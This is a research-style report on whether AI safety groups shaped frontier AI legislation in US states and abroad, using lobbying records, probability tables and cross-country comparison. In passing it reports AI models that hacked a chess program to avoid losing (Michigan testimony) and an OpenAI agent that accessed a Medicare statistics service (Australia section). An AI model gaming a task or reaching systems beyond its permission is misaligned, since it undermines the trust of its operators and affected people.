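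These figures can't show whether spending works, because they come only from states where the bills failed, and there are no comparable totals for New York or Illinois. Companies and their staff can also easily match what the groups spend. Anthropic's employees gave more than $64,000 to candidates and political committees in Massachusetts while legislators there were considering new AI safety rules, according to *Anthropic Employees Donate Over $64,000 To Massachusetts State Campaigns* (Beale, 2026). That is more than both groups reported spending on lobbying in Nebraska, though the Massachusetts donors may have had many motives.

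### Did the groups find the legislators, or the legislators find them?

In Utah, Nebraska and Tennessee, the groups registered lobbyists before anyone introduced a bill. This timing is equally consistent with the groups prompting the bills and with their choosing states where bills were already likely. The Secure AI Project's remark about "inbound interest" from officials points to the second explanation.

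Other evidence also suggests that state officials had their own interest in regulating AI. Utah passed the first state law specifically on generative AI two years before HB 286, so its legislators did not need outsiders to interest them in the subject. In Nebraska, the attorney general, who would have enforced LB 1083, sent someone to support it. The clearest sign of a legislator acting early comes from Massachusetts. Senator Barry Finegold filed *An Act promoting economic development with emerging artificial intelligence models and safety* (Massachusetts Legislature, 2025) in January 2025, well before the first known sign that either group had worked on his proposals. He may have talked to the groups privately, or taken the idea from the recent fight in California.

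However, a legislator who wants a bill on AI may not want these particular provisions. The sponsors in Utah, Nebraska and Tennessee told stories about chatbots and children, but Nebraska's bill also covered models that escape their developer's control, the theft of model weights and confidential summaries of internal risk. Parents who had lost a child to suicide were unlikely to have asked for these provisions. The three bills also closely resembled one another, and an earlier Illinois bill had the same title as Tennessee's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*.

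Most likely, the legislators already had a general wish to regulate AI, and the groups supplied or strongly influenced the parts about catastrophic risk. Yager's conduct fits this well, since he gave up the frontier rules under pressure but kept the protection for children that he had spoken about emotionally. If so, the groups affected what the bills contained more than whether there was a bill. A legislator's staff could also have taken the same provisions from SB 53 without help, so confirming the groups' role would require drafts or emails.

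The groups' choice of states should inflate the link between their presence and the introduction of bills more than the link between their presence and enactment, because it is fairly easy to find a willing sponsor in advance but harder to predict a White House memo. If the groups chose states for their chance of passing a law, they chose badly in three of the five cases in the table.

### Connecticut, Massachusetts, Michigan and Virginia

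Connecticut is the state most likely to have acted without the two groups. Its SB 5, which Governor Ned Lamont signed in 2026, has 39 sections, mostly on chatbots, employment decisions and training, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five*. One section bars frontier developers from punishing employees who report certain catastrophic risks (Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis* (2026)). That section is frontier AI policy, but it is much narrower than the laws in California, New York and Illinois.

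Neither Encode nor the Secure AI Project appears among the dozens of witnesses in the Connecticut General Assembly's *Joint Favorable Report* (2026), which summarises the testimony on the bill. Those who commented on the frontier section included a student from an AI ethics society at Brown University, an entrepreneur and a children's charity, which thought the bill's threshold for catastrophic risk was far too high. Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification of AI, also commented, but on verification and incentives.

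The list doesn't rule out private lobbying. The idea may also have reached Connecticut through California's law, signed by Governor Newsom the previous September, which protects the same kind of employee. Still, the committee gave catastrophic misuse as its reason for the section, and there is no sign in the record that a safety organisation had to persuade it. A state can apparently adopt one modest frontier measure without visible help from these groups.

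Massachusetts, by contrast, has moved towards stricter rules. One bill, S 2630, copied California's text, according to IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session*. But the groups' known work there concerns a later and much stronger proposal. On 24 July 2026 the state Senate attached AI rules to a $575 million economic development bill (Daily Hampshire Gazette, *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill*, 2026). The rules would require outside evaluators to assess each leading developer's frontier models for catastrophic risk at least every 120 days and publish their findings, but the state could not use those findings to halt development.

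Illinois auditors mainly check whether a developer follows its own safety framework, whereas the Massachusetts evaluators would judge how dangerous the models themselves are. OpenAI's head of state policy, Donnie Fowler, compared the first to a yearly car inspection and the second to taking the engine apart and putting it back together (Ryan 2026, *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*). At the Illinois signing, 18 days before the Senate vote, Wisor had complained that a company could follow its plan faithfully and still release something risky, and said that outside evaluation of the models was the next step. His remarks closely match the Massachusetts text, which suggests that the Secure AI Project influenced it, though Wisor may have been describing a proposal that Finegold had already written.

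Both groups supported the Senate's language, and the Secure AI Project wrote to the legislators negotiating the final bill, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. Anthropic sided with them, while OpenAI and Google opposed the rules. The House had passed its version, which had no frontier provisions, by 148 votes to 2, and the two chambers were still negotiating on 3 December. If they don't agree by 5 January 2027, the bill dies (Mendelsohn 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*). A failure would be informative because the groups actively supported the Senate's language, and White House pressure on Republicans could not easily explain the outcome in a state with a Democratic governor.

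In June 2025, Sarah Lightner, a Republican representative in Michigan, introduced HB 4668, which would have required large developers to write and follow safety protocols and hire an outside auditor. Doris testified for it alongside Daniel Kroth of the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment, another safety organisation. Kroth told the House Judiciary Committee about AI models that hacked a chess program to avoid losing, according to MIRS's *What Guardrails Are Needed For AI*. The committee recommended the bill in September 2025, and LegiPlex's *House Bill 4668* (2025) lists no action after that month. The bill had stalled months before the White House wrote its memo on Utah, so federal pressure on individual states can't be the only thing that stops these bills.

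States with lobbyists but no bill are hard to find, because reporters mostly look for lobbyists after a bill has caused a dispute. Virginia may be one. The Alliance for Secure AI Action, a different safety group, registered a lobbyist there in December 2025, according to VPAP, and IAPP does not name Virginia among the states with catastrophic-risk bills in 2026. But IAPP's list is only a set of examples, so it may omit some states, and the Virginia register lists no bill. Several confirmed cases would show that the groups can't produce a bill wherever they choose.

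### One chance in a thousand?

California, New York and Illinois all adopted frontier laws, and all three are among the six states in which the earlier table of jurisdictions either records or suspects a safety presence. If adoption had nothing to do with that presence, and every state were equally likely to adopt, the probability that all three adopters would fall among those six is:

C(6, 3) / C(50, 3) = 20 / 19,600 ≈ 0.001

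The one-in-a-thousand chance is weaker evidence than it looks, because it depends heavily on assumptions that the state records do not support. The next table shows the effect of changing one or two of these assumptions at a time.

| Assumption | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Six states with a safety presence, three independent adopters | 20 / 19,600 | 0.1% |
| Massachusetts and Michigan also had a presence | 56 / 19,600 | 0.3% |
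| Connecticut is a fourth adopter, without a presence | 895 / 230,300 | 0.4% |
| Only the six young, rich, Democratic states could adopt, and three had a presence | 1 / 20 | 5% |
| The same six states, but four had a presence | 4 / 20 | 20% |
| Twenty states really had a presence | 1,140 / 19,600 | 6% |
| Six states with a presence, but only one independent decision | 6 / 50 | 12% |
| Twenty states with a presence and one independent decision | 20 / 50 | 40% |
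| Only the eight states known to have had a full frontier bill could adopt, and all had a presence | 56 / 56 | 100% |

Counting Connecticut makes little difference. The probability that at least three of four adopters would be among the six states (third row) is still well below 1 per cent. One exception has so little effect because the formula treats all 50 states as equally likely to have taken part.

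The number of states with a presence matters far more. Six is the number of states where somebody has noticed the groups, and New York is included mainly because of Encode's own account of its victories. Nobody has shown that no safety organisation was at work in the other 44. If a search of their lobbying registers turned up 14 more states with a presence, the probability would rise almost sixty-fold without any change in what the groups had done.

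The decisions were not fully independent either. Illinois based its law on those of the other two states, and New York rewrote its law to match California's. But counting them as a single decision would overstate how connected they were, because New York's legislature passed its bill before California's bill contained frontier rules. The right figure is between those in the rows for one decision and three decisions.

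The last row matters most, because a state can only enact a frontier bill if somebody introduces one. Full frontier bills are known from California, New York and the six states that IAPP names, and safety organisations worked in all eight. Any three of those states would therefore have had a safety presence, so which three passed a law is not evidence about the organisations' influence. MultiState also mentions a frontier bill in Florida. If no safety organisation worked there, the probability that three states chosen at random from the nine would all have had a safety presence is 56/84, or 67 per cent, which is almost as uninformative.

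That leaves the link between the groups' presence and the introduction of bills, which is the link most distorted by the groups' choice of which states to target. Researchers could test it with existing records. They would list every state where Encode or the Secure AI Project had registered a lobbyist by the end of 2025, before most of the 2026 sessions opened, and count how many of those states and how many of the others introduced a frontier bill. They would still need to interview the sponsors about who first suggested the bill, since the registers can't show whether a legislator had invited the lobbyist.

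## Is an AI safety presence necessary or sufficient across a wider set of countries?

The White House could put pressure on several American states at once, so their decisions on frontier AI were not fully independent. National governments are more independent of one another, and several besides Britain and France have taken positions on severe AI risk. Their record adds to the British evidence that a safety presence is not sufficient to produce binding rules on frontier AI. Judging whether it is necessary depends almost entirely on South Korea, where little is known about who asked for the rules.

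An AI safety presence is necessary for a policy if no country adopts the policy without one, and sufficient if every country that has one adopts the policy. One counterexample refutes either claim. Both are stronger than the claim that safety organisations have influence, since a group can bring a law forward without being necessary or sufficient for it.

### Seven countries

Much of the table below relies on *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar et al., 2026), which compares official measures up to 15 August 2026.

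| Country | Known safety presence | Strongest frontier measure | Who pushed for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Undocumented | Safety duties for some models trained with at least 10^26 operations, in force since 22 January 2026 | The science ministry set the threshold; who advised it is unclear |
| Australia | Campaign groups since 2023 | Plan for mandatory duties and a regulator, 10 November 2026; no bill yet | Ministers, after a hacking incident; safety groups had campaigned for earlier measures |
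| China | Concordia AI; senior scientists | Non-binding framework that covers loss of control, September 2024, updated 2025 | National leaders and a standards committee; scientists had asked for related measures |
| Canada | Yoshua Bengio; later his organisation, LawZero | Safety institute, funded in the 2024 budget | Unclear |
| Japan | Undocumented | Safety institute, February 2024 | Unclear |
| Singapore | Undocumented | Safety institute built on a 2022 research centre | Unclear |
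| India | Undocumented | Voluntary guidelines that propose a safety institute, November 2025 | Unclear |

"Undocumented" does not mean absent, so Japan, Singapore and India drop out of the formal comparison below.

Leaving out Japan, Singapore and India makes little difference. The only counterexample to the claim that a safety presence is necessary would be a country that adopted binding frontier AI rules without one, and none of these three has such rules. Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 lets the government request information and publicly name companies that ignore its guidance, but not fine them. Singapore relies on voluntary frameworks, including one for AI agents from January 2026. India's guidelines propose a database of AI incidents.

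South Korea's AI safety presence is just as poorly documented, but the country has to stay in the comparison because it is the only one of the seven with binding frontier AI duties in force.

### South Korea's computing threshold

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024. The Act combines support for the AI industry with rules on transparency, on AI in sensitive areas such as health care, and on very large models. Its safety duties for frontier AI were the first in any individual country, but similar EU duties had applied since August 2025, and California's law took effect three weeks before the Korean one. Officials called the Korean duties a world first, according to *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026).

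Covered companies must identify, assess and reduce risks, set up a system for handling incidents, and report the results to the science minister. According to the Korean news report *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산* (Kim, 2026), these duties apply only if an AI system meets three conditions. It must have been trained with at least 10^26 operations, use the most advanced AI technology, and threaten widespread and serious effects on life, physical safety or basic rights. A company with a very large model could therefore argue that the model does not meet the third condition.

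The ministry's Enforcement Decree sets the threshold, according to Cooley's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* (2026). Anyone who wanted that threshold had to persuade the ministry, which can be done without a public campaign.

The documented lobbying came from critics. ITIF, a technology think tank in Washington, called compute thresholds "blunt" in *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025). CCIA (2025), a technology industry association, had "serious concerns" about other parts of the draft decree, including its transparency rules. There is no similar evidence that a safety organisation asked for the threshold. Advocacy groups usually publicise their victories, as Encode does, so the lack of any well-known claim of credit is mild evidence that no group was responsible.

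The ministry could also have learned about frontier rules from other governments, since the threshold matches California's and South Korea hosted an international AI summit in 2024. The duties for large models were one part of a broad law that legislators had many reasons to pass. South Korea is therefore probably a counterexample to the claim that a local safety presence is necessary. Records showing that Korean safety researchers advised on the Act or the decree would overturn that judgement.

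### Australia changed its mind twice

Australia has a well-documented AI safety presence. According to *Australians for AI Safety launches new election campaign*, the Australian policy organisation Good Ancestors coordinated a campaign for the 2025 federal election that asked candidates to support a national safety institute and an AI Act with mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI. The campaign published a scorecard of candidates' positions in each electorate.

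The Australian government announced its AI Safety Institute in November 2025. Australians for AI Safety's *AI experts cautiously optimistic about Government’s AI Safety Institute announcement* (2025) said the announcement responded to calls from the safety community dating back to 2023. PauseAI's Australian branch had also listed an institute as one of its three main policy goals. But Australia had already promised one at the Seoul summit in May 2024. The groups may have made the government keep its promise, which is a smaller achievement than giving it the idea.

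Australia's AI safety groups had less success with binding rules. The government abandoned its proposed guardrails for high-risk AI "with almost no explanation" after two and a half years of consultation, according to ADM+S, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making. At the end of 2025, Australia had active safety groups and a new institute but no plan for mandatory rules.

The second change came on 15 July 2026, when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese created an Office of AI in his own department and said that access to the Australian market would come with conditions, according to Clayton Utz's *From Principles to Power Points*. White & Case's *Australian AI Update* describes this as a move from voluntary standards to mandatory ones, with legislation expected early in 2027.

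The frontier rules followed on 10 November. Companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, publish safety frameworks, secure their systems during development and report incidents. A new regulator could impose significant penalties. White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* presents the plan as a response to a June breach in which an OpenAI agent gained access to a Medicare statistics service. OpenAI told the government only in September, in a message to a general inbox that staff checked once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026).

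The breach can't explain the July decision, because the government did not yet know about it. Safety groups might explain that decision, but so might others with an interest in AI regulation. The July package covered copyright and data centres, which mattered to artists and local residents, and the Australian Council of Trade Unions' *Unions strongly welcome PM’s AI safety regulator and regulation* later supported the November plan. The breach explains the timing of the frontier rules much better, since the government announced them with the results of its review of the incident.

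The safety community may still have influenced their content. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reports that the review recommended the government consider making companies report "misaligned behavior" as well as cyber incidents. A review of a hacking incident would be expected to cover hacking, but misalignment is a term from AI safety research. The reviewers may have taken it from local groups, the new institute or the news.

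Australia therefore shows that a country can have a safety presence for years without adopting binding frontier rules. If Parliament passes the planned law in 2027, Australia will have both, but the breach will make it hard to know how much the safety groups contributed.

### China and Canada

China's binding rules mostly address problems other than catastrophic risk. Since August 2023, generative AI services that could influence public opinion have had to register with regulators and pass a security assessment. The assessment includes discrimination, reliability and "core socialist values", according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). A separate framework from a national standards committee covers weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control, but it is only guidance.

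China has a safety presence. In July 2025 Concordia AI, a social enterprise, and the nonprofit Shanghai AI Laboratory published a framework with "red lines" that models should not cross, covering cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control. Two months later the standards committee updated its framework and made preventing loss of control a principle. The timing is consistent with Concordia's framework having influenced the update, but the committee had published its first version ten months before Concordia's framework, and President Xi Jinping had called for early warning and emergency response in April 2025.

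Scientists may have had influence earlier. In September 2024 Andrew Yao, Zhang Hongjiang and Xue Lan signed an international statement asking governments to create institutions for AI "emergency preparedness". By December the committee had drafted a guide to AI emergencies, and in February 2025 the national emergency plan listed AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. But China has had a unified emergency system since the early 2000s, and officials could have added AI to it routinely.

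The Chinese case also shows that measures of safety presence do not always work abroad. Chinese groups don't register lobbyists or publish election scorecards, so a researcher who counted these would find no safety presence. Working with a leading laboratory may be a better way to reach Chinese officials.

Canada is weaker evidence against sufficiency than it first appears. It has no frontier AI law even though Bengio, probably the best-known scientist warning about catastrophic AI risk, is based there. But Bengio is an individual, and he founded his safety organisation, LawZero, only in 2025. Some of his influence may also have been abroad, since the British government put him on its AI taskforce's advisory board in 2023.

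The failure of Canada's AI and Data Act is also poor evidence. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* records that it failed in a House of Commons committee. The government introduced it in 2022 as part of a larger digital bill, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It was a general AI bill, so we can infer little from its failure about whether Canadian legislators would have rejected rules for frontier models.

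### Which combinations lead to binding rules?

Qualitative comparative analysis uses a table of countries to identify which combinations of conditions lead to an outcome. The sociologist Charles Ragin introduced it in the 1980s for studies with too few cases for ordinary statistics. A researcher gives each country a 1 or 0 for every condition and for the outcome, then groups the countries that share the same conditions. If two groups have the same outcome and differ in only one condition, that condition made no difference in that combination, and the researcher deletes it. The remaining conditions give a formula for the outcome. Unlike Mill's method of difference, this method allows for causes that work only in combination and for several routes to the same policy.

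A simple version needs two conditions, safety presence and whether, in December 2026, a general AI law with binding duties for companies was in force or expected within months. The outcome is whether binding national frontier duties were in force in December 2026. The table adds Britain from the earlier comparison and leaves out France, whose binding rules come from the EU. South Korea's 0 for safety presence is provisional, and Canada's 1 is generous. Canada scores 0 for a general law because its bill failed.

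| Country | Safety presence | General AI law | Frontier duties in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Britain | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Canada | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| China | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| South Korea | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Only South Korea has the outcome, and it combines a general AI law with no safety presence. We can't drop safety presence from the formula, because Australia also has a general law in preparation but has safety groups and lacks the outcome. The formula is therefore "a general AI law and no safety presence", which, taken literally, means that safety organisations prevent frontier rules.

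This result is unreliable because it depends on two doubtful entries. South Korea may have had a safety presence that nobody has documented, and Australia has announced frontier duties that it may enact within months. The next table shows the formula that results from each way of scoring these two countries.

| | Australia's plan does not count | Australia's plan counts |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea had little safety presence | General law and no safety presence | General law; safety presence is irrelevant |
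| South Korea had a safety presence | No formula, because two identical cases have different outcomes | General law and safety presence |

In the right-hand column, reclassifying South Korea makes safety presence part of the formula instead of irrelevant. But this is only because every country with a general law would then have a safety presence, so one could not tell from the table whether it was needed. Adding Japan, Singapore and India with zeros throughout would not change any of the four results.

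In all four versions, a safety presence without a general AI law did not lead to binding frontier duties, as Britain, Canada and China show. This finding is less informative because South Korea's frontier duties are part of its general AI law, so having such a law is close to being part of the outcome.

Adding political culture and the location of AI companies as conditions would make the problem worse, because there would be 16 possible combinations and five countries could cover at most five of them. The method is useful here mainly for showing which facts the conclusion depends on. The most valuable of these to establish is who advised South Korea's science ministry.

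### Are the safety institutes comparable?

Many more countries would count as adopters if the measure were having a safety institute rather than having binding rules. But *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a 2024 comparison by the think tank Centre for Future Generations, shows that institutes with similar names can be very different policies.

Britain's institute began with £100 million. Canada allocated C$50 million over five years, less than a third as much at 2024 exchange rates. Singapore's institute grew out of the country's Digital Trust Centre, which had received S$50 million in 2022. It was unclear how much of that remained, and Japan's budget was also unclear. These figures are old and cover different periods, so they allow only a rough ranking, with Britain well ahead.

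Staffing differed too, although comparable headcounts are harder to find. Within 81 days, the body that became the British institute had recruited people with a combined 50 years of experience at leading AI laboratories. The institute could test models thoroughly if companies cooperated. The EU's AI Office, the EU's member of the institute network, was the only body in the comparison with the power to enforce a law, but it still lacked specialists, and its safety unit had no head after more than 100 days.

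Their work also varied. Britain tested models before and after release, while Japan concentrated on how to design such tests. Singapore's centre also worked on identifying AI-generated content. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe* describes an institute that will monitor and test AI and advise existing regulators. Under the November plan, a separate regulator would impose penalties. The British institute has no basis in law, whereas Digital Watch's *South Korea sets the global standard for frontier AI regulation* reports that South Korea's AI Basic Act gives its institute one.

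Singapore gave an existing research centre a new role, which is a much smaller decision than building a £100 million institute. The centre opened about six months before ChatGPT and joined the international network later. A researcher who dated Singapore's policy by the centre's opening would wrongly conclude that Singapore acted before Britain.

For these reasons, the creation of an institute is too vague an outcome for testing the influence of safety organisations. A better measure would be whether a public body regularly tests frontier models for severe risks before release. Britain clearly met that standard, but it is much less certain how many of the others did.

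### What country scores leave out

Published scores of national AI policy describe policies but don't explain why countries adopted them. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* scored seven jurisdictions in February 2025 on 15 objectives, such as registering models, assessing risks and reporting incidents. Britain and Canada each met only one objective, which was having an institute. South Korea and China each met three in full and several more in part.

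Britain had one of the strongest safety communities and one of the lowest scores, but this is poor evidence that safety organisations weaken policy, because the scoring method largely explains the low score. Fourteen of the 15 objectives concern rules for developers or the courts, so the British institute's testing earned a single point, the same as Canada's much smaller institute. China, by contrast, got credit for registration rules it had introduced mainly to control content.

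Prabhakar and colleagues avoid part of this problem by scoring a country's whole set of policies and recording legal force separately from detail. They say their framework covers what policies provide on paper, not how well governments enforce them or what they achieve. The framework could give a comparison a better measure of the outcome, but not of the cause.

The 2026 Global Index on Responsible AI covers 135 countries and jurisdictions and includes evidence on civil-society participation. But civil society includes unions, consumer groups and privacy campaigners, so a high score need not mean that anyone in the country works on catastrophic risk.

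## Do company location and political culture explain the pattern better?

The three American states with frontier laws have other things in common besides active safety organisations. Democrats govern all three, and California is home to most of the leading AI companies. Either fact might have led to the laws without help from safety organisations.

Company location explains little outside California. Political culture explains more, because a state's party and wealth predict whether it enacted a frontier law about as well as the known presence of safety organisations does. But party and wealth do not predict which states introduced frontier bills. Neither explanation shows why some states addressed catastrophic risk while others with similar politics regulated chatbots and insurers.

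### Companies can help or hurt a bill

A state with leading AI developers has some advantages in regulating them. Legislators can consult local engineers, the state's courts can easily exercise jurisdiction over the companies, and AI is a local news story. Such a state also attracts people who worry about AI, which makes company location a confounder. But the companies can use the jobs and tax revenue they provide to bargain for weaker rules.

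Brookings found signs of both effects in its study of 386 state AI bills from 2025. Bills tended not to pass in rich states with Democratic-leaning voters, and the researchers speculated that technology companies there persuade legislators to stall them. Yet bills were even more likely to stall in states with weak business environments, perhaps because few local experts or companies pressed for them. Neither result is a good test of company location, because the study measured general business conditions, such as access to capital, rather than where AI developers are based. It also counted bills still under consideration as not passed.

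A simple formula shows how much company location could distort a comparison. Let *T* be the effect of safety organisations' presence on the probability of a frontier law, and *g* the effect of hosting a leading developer. Let *p*₁ be the share of places with safety organisations that host such a developer, and *p*₀ the share among the other places. If the two effects simply add up:

Observed difference = *T* + *g* × (*p*₁ − *p*₀)

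If safety organisations cluster where the companies are, *p*₁ is larger than *p*₀. Ignoring location then overstates the organisations' effect if companies make laws more likely, and understates it if they make laws less likely.

In the United States the clustering is weak. Encode and the Secure AI Project have backed frontier bills in at least eight states, and three of these (37.5 per cent) enacted a full frontier law. None of the other 42 states did. Only California clearly hosts a leading developer among the eight (12.5 per cent), and Washington and Texas arguably do among the 42 (4.8 per cent), a difference of less than 8 percentage points. Even if hosting a developer raised the probability of a law from 0 to 1, so that *g* equalled 1, location would explain less than 8 points of the 37.5-point gap in enactment. Counting New York as a host would raise that limit to about 20 points.

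Company location therefore can't explain most of the pattern, mainly because the two groups also worked in states such as Utah and Nebraska. However, the formula leaves out the possibility that companies and safety organisations strengthen each other's effect in California, and that California's law may have influenced other states.

### Washington State, Texas and Illinois

Washington State is the best counterexample to the location explanation, because Microsoft and Amazon have their headquarters there but the state has no law on frontier AI. It is also one of the six young, rich, Democratic states that Denford and colleagues identified, and its legislators are willing to regulate AI. In the 2026 session they passed laws on companion chatbots, health insurers' use of AI and forged digital likenesses, according to *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) by Engine, a group that lobbies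 for startups.

Microsoft and Amazon may have used their influence to prevent a frontier AI law in Washington State. If so, we might expect to find a failed frontier bill, as in Utah, but neither CSIS's list of frontier bills nor the other available lists include one from Washington. The lists may be incomplete, and companies can discourage a bill before anyone introduces it. But we would see much the same thing if nobody had pressed for frontier rules there. No safety organisation is known to have campaigned in the state, though nobody seems to have searched its lobbying records.

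Texas is a weaker counterexample. Parinandi and colleagues name both Texas and California as centres of AI innovation, but Republicans control the Texas government, which could explain the missing law just as well. The state's legislature also meets only every other year and did not meet in 2026, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Key Takeaways on Proposed State AI and Privacy Laws* (2026). Texas has therefore had only one regular session since California's first frontier bill.

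A state can pass an AI safety law without hosting a leading developer, as Illinois did. Dougherty reported that when Governor Pritzker signed the law, he complained that Congress and the president had not passed similar legislation because many were "captive to special interests". His complaint was about national politics and did not depend on having AI companies in Illinois. New York is harder to classify. Engine counts it among the states most central to AI development, but the largest developers have their headquarters elsewhere.

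Company location explains the pattern no better abroad. Britain, Canada and China all have notable AI developers but had no binding frontier duties in force by December 2026. Australia has no leading developer, yet its government plans such duties. South Korea fits the explanation better, since it has both large AI developers and binding rules. In France, the wish to protect a national company worked against regulation. Companies' positions on regulation seem to matter more than their locations, and those positions can change, as when OpenAI endorsed Illinois's bill after opposing similar ones in California.

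### Party control predicts laws better than bills

Party control makes little difference to whether states pass AI laws in general. By July 2026, according to Brennen, 69 per cent of states where Democrats held the governorship and both legislative chambers had enacted an AI law that year, compared with 61 per cent of those where Republicans did. Eight of the Republican states and six of the Democratic ones had passed laws on companion chatbots or similar products. But only Democratic states have enacted frontier laws.

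Denford and colleagues' work lets us compare this explanation directly with the presence of safety organisations. They found two profiles of states that introduce many AI bills: Democratic-leaning states with young populations, and high-income states with Democratic governors. Ten states fit at least one profile. They include all three states with full frontier laws, as well as Connecticut, which enacted a narrow measure, and Massachusetts, where a strict one is pending.

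If every state were equally likely to adopt, the chance that three adopters would all be among these ten is C(10, 3) / C(50, 3), or 0.6 per cent. For the eight states where the safety organisations worked, it is 0.3 per cent. The two explanations therefore fit the three adopters about equally well. Counting Connecticut as a fourth adopter favours the political profile, because the probability falls to about 0.1 per cent for the profile and rises to 1.1 per cent for the organisations' presence.

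Whether to count Connecticut is debatable. IAPP's *Notable AI privacy bills hit finish line* describes the state's law as having frontier requirements with thresholds similar to those in Illinois. But while Connecticut's law may cover the same companies as Illinois's, it requires much less of them because it only protects whistleblowers.

The political profile is much worse at predicting bills. Utah, Nebraska, Tennessee and Michigan all had frontier bills, but none is among the ten states. Denford and colleagues even put all four in the groups they associate with little AI legislation, the first three because of their Republican voters and Michigan because of its older and poorer population. The safety organisations' work could explain why frontier bills appeared in these unpromising states, although the organisations may have gone there because they had found a willing legislator.

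Comparing states by party can also miss disagreements within a party. In Florida, Governor Ron DeSantis promoted AI rules while the House Speaker, a fellow Republican, preferred to wait for federal regulators, and the bills struggled in the House, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Bills Stall in GOP States Despite Lingering Safety Concerns* (2026). One officeholder can therefore decide the outcome even when a state's party control and voters stay the same.

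Party positions on AI were also unsettled until recently. For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff surveyed 129 state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022 and studied how AI laws passed in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. Support was broad at first because AI was not yet associated with either party. Advocates could present it as part of whichever existing policy area was politically easiest, a tactic the researchers call "subsystem shopping". This became harder as lobbying grew more coordinated and proposals more demanding. Only about 2 per cent of the legislators invited took the survey, so the case studies are probably better evidence.

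The frontier bills that also protected children look like examples of this tactic. If so, political culture and advocacy overlap as explanations, because a conservative legislature's response depends partly on how advocates present the bill.

### What did the statistical studies measure?

The most detailed estimates come from Parinandi and colleagues, who used a list of 181 AI bills from 2018 to 2022, 27 of which were enacted by states. In their main model, they followed each state year by year until it adopted its first AI law, then dropped that state from the data. This let them estimate how a state's characteristics affect whether and when it adopts a law. They modelled the introduction of bills separately.

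The table shows some of their coefficients as odds ratios. A ratio above 1 means a factor goes with higher odds, and a ratio below 1 means it goes with lower odds.

| Factor | Odds of adopting a first AI law | Odds of introducing an AI bill |
|---|---|---|
| Full Democratic control | 8.9 (weak evidence) | 1.0 (no clear link) |
| One more percentage point of the vote for Trump | 0.92 (no clear link) | 0.89 |
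| One more percentage point of unemployment | 0.35 | 0.66 |
| One more unit of state economic activity, based on its share of the US economy | 1.35 (weak evidence) | 1.0 (no clear link) |

The odds ratio of 8.9 is very uncertain, with a rough 95 per cent range from 0.8, a slight negative effect, to about 100. An odds ratio of 8.9 would raise a 10 per cent chance of adoption to about 50 per cent. The model has 15 predictors and is based on at most 27 enactments, so a few more laws could change its estimates a lot.

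The study's clearest result, that higher inflation goes with fewer AI laws, doesn't help compare states because the researchers used the national inflation rate, which is the same for every state in a given year.

Their data may also be imperfect. They took the bills from the National Conference of State Legislatures, and UC Davis Graduate School of Management's *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle* reports that nearly 400 of about 1,500 bills in that organisation's database had nothing to do with AI. Parinandi and colleagues read the bills to classify them, which should have caught some errors. The UC Davis team has since identified 1,116 relevant bills from 2020 to 2025, of which 175 became law, and is still studying which political and economic factors predict them.

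Parinandi and colleagues also examined more than 1,700 individual votes. They found that Republicans were 16 percentage points less likely than Democrats to support bills that protected consumers from AI, but found no clear party difference on other AI bills, most of which promoted economic growth. Frontier bills seem closer to consumer protection, yet every House Republican who voted on Illinois's bill supported it. Final votes are a poor guide to opposition, however, because leaders rarely schedule bills they expect to lose, and even Republicans backed 84 per cent of the consumer bills.

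None of these studies measures the presence of safety organisations or the location of AI developers, so they can't show that party or wealth matters more than either of those factors. If safety organisations preferred Democratic states, the estimate for Democratic control might include some of their influence. That probably made little difference before 2023, because few safety organisations lobbied state legislatures then.

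### Colorado and Texas

Some states may be in the habit of regulating new technology. Colorado is a good test because it was among the first to regulate AI. It enacted 13 laws mainly about AI between 2021 and early 2026, according to CAID's *State Spotlight* (2026), a report based on a tracker of state AI bills.

The best known of these laws, from 2024, covered "high-risk" AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. It would have required developers and businesses using these systems to assess risks and prevent discrimination. Legislators delayed the law, and a court paused its enforcement after a lawsuit that the US Justice Department joined. Engine reports that in May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that mostly requires companies to inform consumers.

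Texas passed its own broad law in 2025, the Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act. It makes state agencies disclose their use of AI and bans some uses, such as generating sexual material involving children. It also gives companies more leeway. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, notes that companies can avoid prosecution for violations they discover themselves if they follow a recognised plan for managing AI risks. The law also set up a "sandbox" in which companies can test products under lighter rules.

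The two laws reflect different political aims, but neither addresses catastrophic risk, so a habit of regulating AI is not enough to produce frontier policy. Texas provides the clearest evidence that culture affects which risks legislators take seriously. Giovanni Capriglione, the sponsor of the Texas law, told Bloomberg Government that states disagreed over whether to regulate "what AI could theoretically do" or specific uses they did not want. He preferred the second approach, which would rule out most frontier bills because they concern disasters that have not happened. He gave this explanation months after the law passed, so he may partly have been defending the result.

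Outside organisations may also have contributed to the Texan approach. According to Cato, several state efforts appear to follow a model bill from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group, and that bill includes a sandbox. Advocates on the other side of the debate can therefore be partly responsible for policies that seem to reflect a state's political culture.

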